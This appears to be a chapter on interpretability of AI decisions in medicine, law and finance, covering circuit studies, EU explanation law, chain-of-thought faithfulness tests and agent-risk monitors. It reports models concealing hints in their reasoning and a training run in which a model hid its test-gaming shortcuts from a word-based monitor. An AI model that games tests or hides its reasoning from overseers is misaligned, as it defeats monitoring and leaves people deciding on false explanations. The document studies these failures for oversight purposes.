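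In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with GPT-2 small, an old language model. The model's task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale searched for circuits using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a usable circuit. A program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic.

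Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behavior mainly in the network's early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so the statements described different mechanisms. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38% of the time, so the search does better than chance, but not well enough for two auditors to rely on it.

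Both results could be correct. Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and kept the search method the same, while Mahale also changed the method. Auditors who all used the same method might find interchangeable circuits, and an auditor who used another method might find a different circuit. Both studies used very narrow tasks and models much smaller than current ones.

Interventions can also be easy to overinterpret. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave language models two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with those from the simpler question about the hero. In 28 of 32 tests across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neuron in common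 could each cause the change alone. The claim that a particular group of neurons produces the answer can therefore be true of more than one group.

Yavuz's other experiment used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about a different capital also changed almost nothing. The model apparently relied on these neurons for something other than information about the particular city, so the 27% drop is weaker evidence than it first appears that they held the answer.

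### What European law asks for

Courts have to decide what counts as an explanation without waiting for researchers to agree. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The leading case on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

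The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarizes the ruling. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

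The words "actually applied" support Rudin's side. A stand-in like the race formula would probably not satisfy the ruling, because it describes a procedure that nobody applied. But under the ruling, the true computation isn't always an adequate explanation either, since a list of network weights would be accurate but unintelligible. The ruling also doesn't ban black boxes. A lender can rerun one with different data and truthfully report what would have changed the result, though the lender would still have to explain how it used the customer's data.

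The AI Act words this differently, giving people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. People must ask the organization that used the system, not its developer. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

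Article 86 doesn't mention the procedure "actually applied." A bank might satisfy it by saying that a score counted for half of the decision and that the customer's debts were the main problem, without describing how the model computed the score. The European consumer organization BEUC argues for a stronger reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), in which explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

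It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. An Austrian government manual (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own date may not have moved. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that until they apply, no system is high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. The data protection ruling doesn't depend on these dates.

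### Where the views part

Rudin and the developers of partly readable models disagree about how much a readable last step is worth. A developer of a method like TICL³ could help resolve this by changing only the features with zero weight and counting how often the prediction changes. If it almost never changed, the visible formula would be close to a full account of the model's reasoning, but if it often changed, the formula would be little better than a post hoc explanation. Researchers already test prototype networks in a similar way by changing the pixels outside the highlighted box.

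Rudin disagrees with Selbæk and Hammer over whether an explanation that closely matches the black box is good enough. An average R² can't settle this, because a rejected applicant needs the explanation to be right in their own case. A more informative test would measure the match only among people near the cutoff, and check whether the changes an explanation recommends reverse the decision. Good results would weaken Rudin's objection. But if a GAM with a few interactions were as accurate as the black box, there would be little reason to accept even a small mismatch.

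Researchers who study circuits disagree about whether different circuits are versions of one mechanism. Two teams could analyze the same large model with different methods, then each predict the effects of interventions that neither had tried. If their predictions agreed and were correct, the differences between their diagrams would matter much less. If the predictions disagreed, a regulator would have little reason to accept either team's account as the model's reasoning.

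Experiments can't decide what kind of explanation a rejected applicant is owed. An engineer looking for a bug may need the model's internal steps, while the applicant may need to know which entry was wrong or what to change before applying again. Someone who thinks people have a right to know the procedure itself won't be satisfied by a list of changes that would reverse the decision, even if the list is reliable. Courts will have to settle whether such a list is enough, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports a right to know the procedure more than the wording of Article 86 does.

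## Can language models be interpretable enough for medicine, law and finance?

Nobody can follow how a large language model reaches an answer the way a nurse can follow a scoring system. A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that changed its answer, and the language models that researchers have designed to be interpretable are still small. When a few checkable facts are enough to make a decision, it is usually better to use a language model to help write a small interpretable model, and then use only the small model to make the decision.

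A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Many decisions in medicine, law and finance depend on doctors' notes, witness statements or contracts, and no other kind of model handles such text nearly as well.

### Why a few columns are not enough

Free text has no columns with fixed meanings. A designer could make a column for every word, but "pain" appears in both "severe chest pain" and "denies any pain," and "discharge" can mean leaving the hospital or fluid from a wound. A model that used only five words would be easy to read but often wrong.

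Other constraints fail on text for the same reason. A designer can require that a GAM's predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. But in a doctor's notes, high blood pressure may appear as "180/110," "hypertensive" or "pressure still up," so the designer has no single number to constrain.

Language models represent a word differently depending on the words around it. This takes a huge number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model by current standards, has about 20 billion. Reading them at one per second would take more than 600 years, and a single parameter means nothing by itself.

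### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out steps before they give a final answer. If these steps were faithful, they would explain each decision in plain English. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether the steps are faithful by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful steps should mention the hint.

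*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded during training for exploiting hints used them more, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of the 498 questions were on graduate-level science, and the rest came from a general test of 57 subjects, including law and medicine. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

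How often a hint was acknowledged in the reasoning depended heavily on its type. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given before. The last two rates are more worrying for practical use, because medical and legal files contain many earlier conclusions and other people's opinions.

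These rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. For the professor's opinion, a grader that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave the 53.9%, while a method that first looked for certain keywords gave 97.3% on the same responses. The rates can differ because reasoning can mention a professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

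Patients and loan applicants usually see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often. Young compared the two by searching for keywords:

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
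| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young thinks the models suppress the information. Some final answers may instead leave it out because they are short, since the prompt asked the model to select one option. In either case, a person who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Tests on medical and credit decisions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Blacking out a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

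Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that many steps were rationalizations. They add that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this is true only of the rates, not the counts. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so its rate of improvement is based on only eight questions. Its average accuracy fell by two percentage points after the removals, which means they harmed more answers than they fixed.

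A step can also matter even if removing it doesn't change the result. Suppose a patient has all four items on the ward score, for a total of 9 points against a threshold of 5. Removing any one item leaves at least 6 points, so the nurse still calls the doctor. By this test, none of the items mattered, although their sum is the whole calculation. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on the influence of the steps.

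Their other main result is harder to dismiss. When they added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in 51% of cases. If a doctor pasted in a colleague's mistaken diagnosis, the model could repeat it with a medical justification that seems independent of the colleague's opinion.

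Lending regulators care whether a lender's stated reason for refusing an applicant is the real one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a language model can write a fluent reason with no basis in the data, and that applicants may find it more persuasive than the correct one.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) check language models' explanations of their own financial predictions against SHAP values. This check is imperfect because SHAP is itself a post hoc method. The three small language models in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* also predicted poorly, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64 for bankruptcy and 0.59 to 0.67 for loan repayment, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of their predictions would be of little use to a lender.

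### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Developers who penalize bad reasoning in training may make a model's written reasoning less complete instead of improving it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

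According to Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

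This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google uses it to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A bank could easily introduce such a penalty deliberately, for example by penalizing a model for mentioning an applicant's race. The model might then stop mentioning race but continue to use it.

### The case for reading it anyway

Written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help other language models predict how a model will behave. One of its measures is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations correct:

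$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected 11% to 36.5% of their errors. For comparison, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would correct a third of the errors. The results were similar when the predictors saw the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, though even the best ones left almost two thirds of the errors uncorrected.

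The hint tests may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to a lab result that supports the hinted answer. If the lab result then determines the answer, reasoning that cites only the lab result is incomplete but not false. That may be enough for a doctor checking the diagnosis, but it isn't enough for a court that wants to know whether a police officer's opinion influenced a risk assessment.

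*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models' explanations of themselves are faithful, partly because models tend to agree with their users. But it also describes the existing tests of faithfulness as unsuitable for such explanations.

A model's written reasoning is most useful when it reveals a problem. A doctor who reads that the model followed a colleague's opinion has good grounds to look again, but finding no mention of the opinion reveals very little. The doctor can also check any facts in the reasoning, such as a potassium level, against the patient's record, whether or not those facts caused the answer.

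Even this benefit may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Language models built to be read

Some researchers want to make the network itself readable instead of relying on what it writes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main designs.

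One way to make a language model more interpretable is to add a concept layer, as concept bottleneck models do for images. But writing text takes far more information than any list of named concepts can hold, so a model called CB-LLM has a second channel of unnamed numbers alongside its concepts. Training removes information about the listed concepts from this channel, so the model has to get it from the concept scores. All other information still passes through the unnamed numbers, which nobody can interpret.

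Another design, the mixture-of-experts model, has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. People can see which experts the router selected, but developers usually divide the work among experts for efficiency, so an expert may not correspond to any topic or skill. Newer versions use hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in the hope that each will handle a single feature. With so many, training can leave some largely unused.

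John Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack language model (2023) instead makes the last step a sum. It gives every word several fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors, which can capture different meanings. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

$$\text{output} = \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \text{every } \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Each v is a sense vector, and each α is a weight that depends on the context. Suppose that, before weighting, one sense of "discharge" adds 3 points to the score for "pus" and another adds 2 points to the score for "home." After a sentence about a wound, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.1, so "discharge" contributes 2.4 points to "pus" and 0.2 to "home." A developer can edit one sense vector and know which scores will change.

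A Backpack model needed about a third more parameters than a standard one to predict text about as well (170 million against 124 million). The sum is readable, but an ordinary network computes its weights, so the sum doesn't show why the first sense got a weight of 0.8. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may not capture meanings that combine in more complicated ways.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's whole calculation readable in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to many others and takes part in unrelated calculations. The team forced most connection weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron kept only a few connections. The circuit for a simple task can then be small enough to draw on a page.

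In one such task, the model has to close quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can follow this calculation from start to finish, as they can with a scoring system.

Sparser models were easier to read but less capable, and the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, hundreds of times fewer than GPT-OSS 20B has. Sparse networks also run inefficiently on current hardware. For these reasons, the team also trained sparse models together with ordinary dense ones, with simple mappings between them, so that features found in the sparse model could help explain the dense one. The sparse model is then used to explain a black box instead of replacing it.

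Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most readable language models only at small or moderate scale. They also warn that sparsity does not guarantee meaning, because a neuron with few connections can still respond to several unrelated things. Closing a quotation is also a much simpler task than judging whether a witness statement is credible. None of these designs is close to replacing the language models that people now use in medicine, law and finance.

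### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can also help build an interpretable model without taking part in its decisions. In the Medical Heuristic Learning system of Xu and colleagues, for example, a language model writes and edits a short program of rules. The program can be a series of if-then questions or a scoring system, and the language model suggests thresholds based on medical knowledge. The system keeps each valid version, so a hospital can see what changed. If a laboratory retires a blood test, the language model starts from the old rules and edits them for the new data.

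This avoids unfaithful reasoning, because the program's rules are the calculation that produces the decision. The program always gives the same answer to the same input, and a change to the language model can't affect it. Doctors can test the rules and reject them before any patient depends on them.

It is still unclear why the language model proposed those rules and not others. This matters less than not knowing why a model made a decision, because people can judge a rule by its content and its results. If the model proposes zip code as a feature in a credit score, a reviewer can object. But reviewing the proposed features doesn't reveal which useful ones the model left out.

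The greater limitation is that the rules need tabular data. If the facts are in free text, someone has to extract them, and a hospital may want to use a language model for this. The system then resembles a concept bottleneck model in which only the second stage is readable. If the language model extracts each of five items correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five will be right for only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of patients.

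These errors are at least easy to check. The language model can quote the sentence where it found each item, and a nurse can compare the item with that sentence without knowing how the network works. Giving the program only a yes or no for each item also reduces leakage.

In law, this approach suits some questions much better than others. Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice. A language model could extract the two dates from the file, and a one-line rule could decide whether the notice was valid. A lawyer could check the dates and the rule in a minute. Whether a landlord took "reasonable care" is different, because nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. A short rule would leave some of them out, and if the language model reported whether the landlord took reasonable care, the model would be making the decision instead of the rule.

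### How Barclays researchers monitor agents

Some tasks in finance can't be reduced to a few rules, especially when a language model works as an agent that looks up data, sends messages or places trades. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays tried to predict an agent's next action from the model's internal numbers. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the system as a research setup. An earlier paper with the same main title as the Barclays study (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applied similar methods to trading strategies, sentiment analysis and bias.

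Their monitor averages the network's internal numbers over the last 32 tokens before an action. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, then approximates these numbers with a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Finally, a logistic regression uses between 200 and 2,000 of the features to estimate whether the agent needs an outside tool, such as a source of market data. A second model estimates whether the next action is low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater compared these monitors with versions that used the original internal numbers, which nobody can interpret:

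| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B, readable features | GPT-OSS 20B, original numbers | Gemma 3 27B, readable features | Gemma 3 27B, original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the action? | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

Using the readable features therefore lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Tatsat and Shater accept this loss because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. The accuracy figures for risk are also less impressive than they look, because most actions were low risk. Always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma. The readable monitor identified 49 of 69 high-risk actions with GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 with Gemma.

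The monitor might be most useful for catching omissions. In one test, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the monitor flagged about three quarters of these failures. But it also predicted that a tool was needed in 23% of the steps that did not require one. In a trading example from another dataset, it rated all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up an order or an account.

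The features are also only partly readable. A language model labeled each one after seeing the texts that activated it most strongly. Some labels make sense, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication" for risky actions, but others, such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences," hardly explain why an agent needs a tool.

Tatsat and Shater also set selected features to zero to see whether the monitor's output changed. With GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed 4 of 10 decisions about whether a tool was needed. With Gemma, removing 200 reversed only 1 of 10. They point out that this test shows what the monitor relies on, but that they would have to change the features while the agent is running to find out what causes it to act.

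A bank can use such a monitor only if it has access to the model's internal numbers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that the most powerful models are often proprietary, so outsiders can't apply most of these methods to them. They also consider translating internal signals into terms that professionals can use a major unsolved problem. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on a clinically relevant feature, not that two layers of the network interact. This work has barely begun in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that measured how far a model's written reasoning departs from its internal processing.
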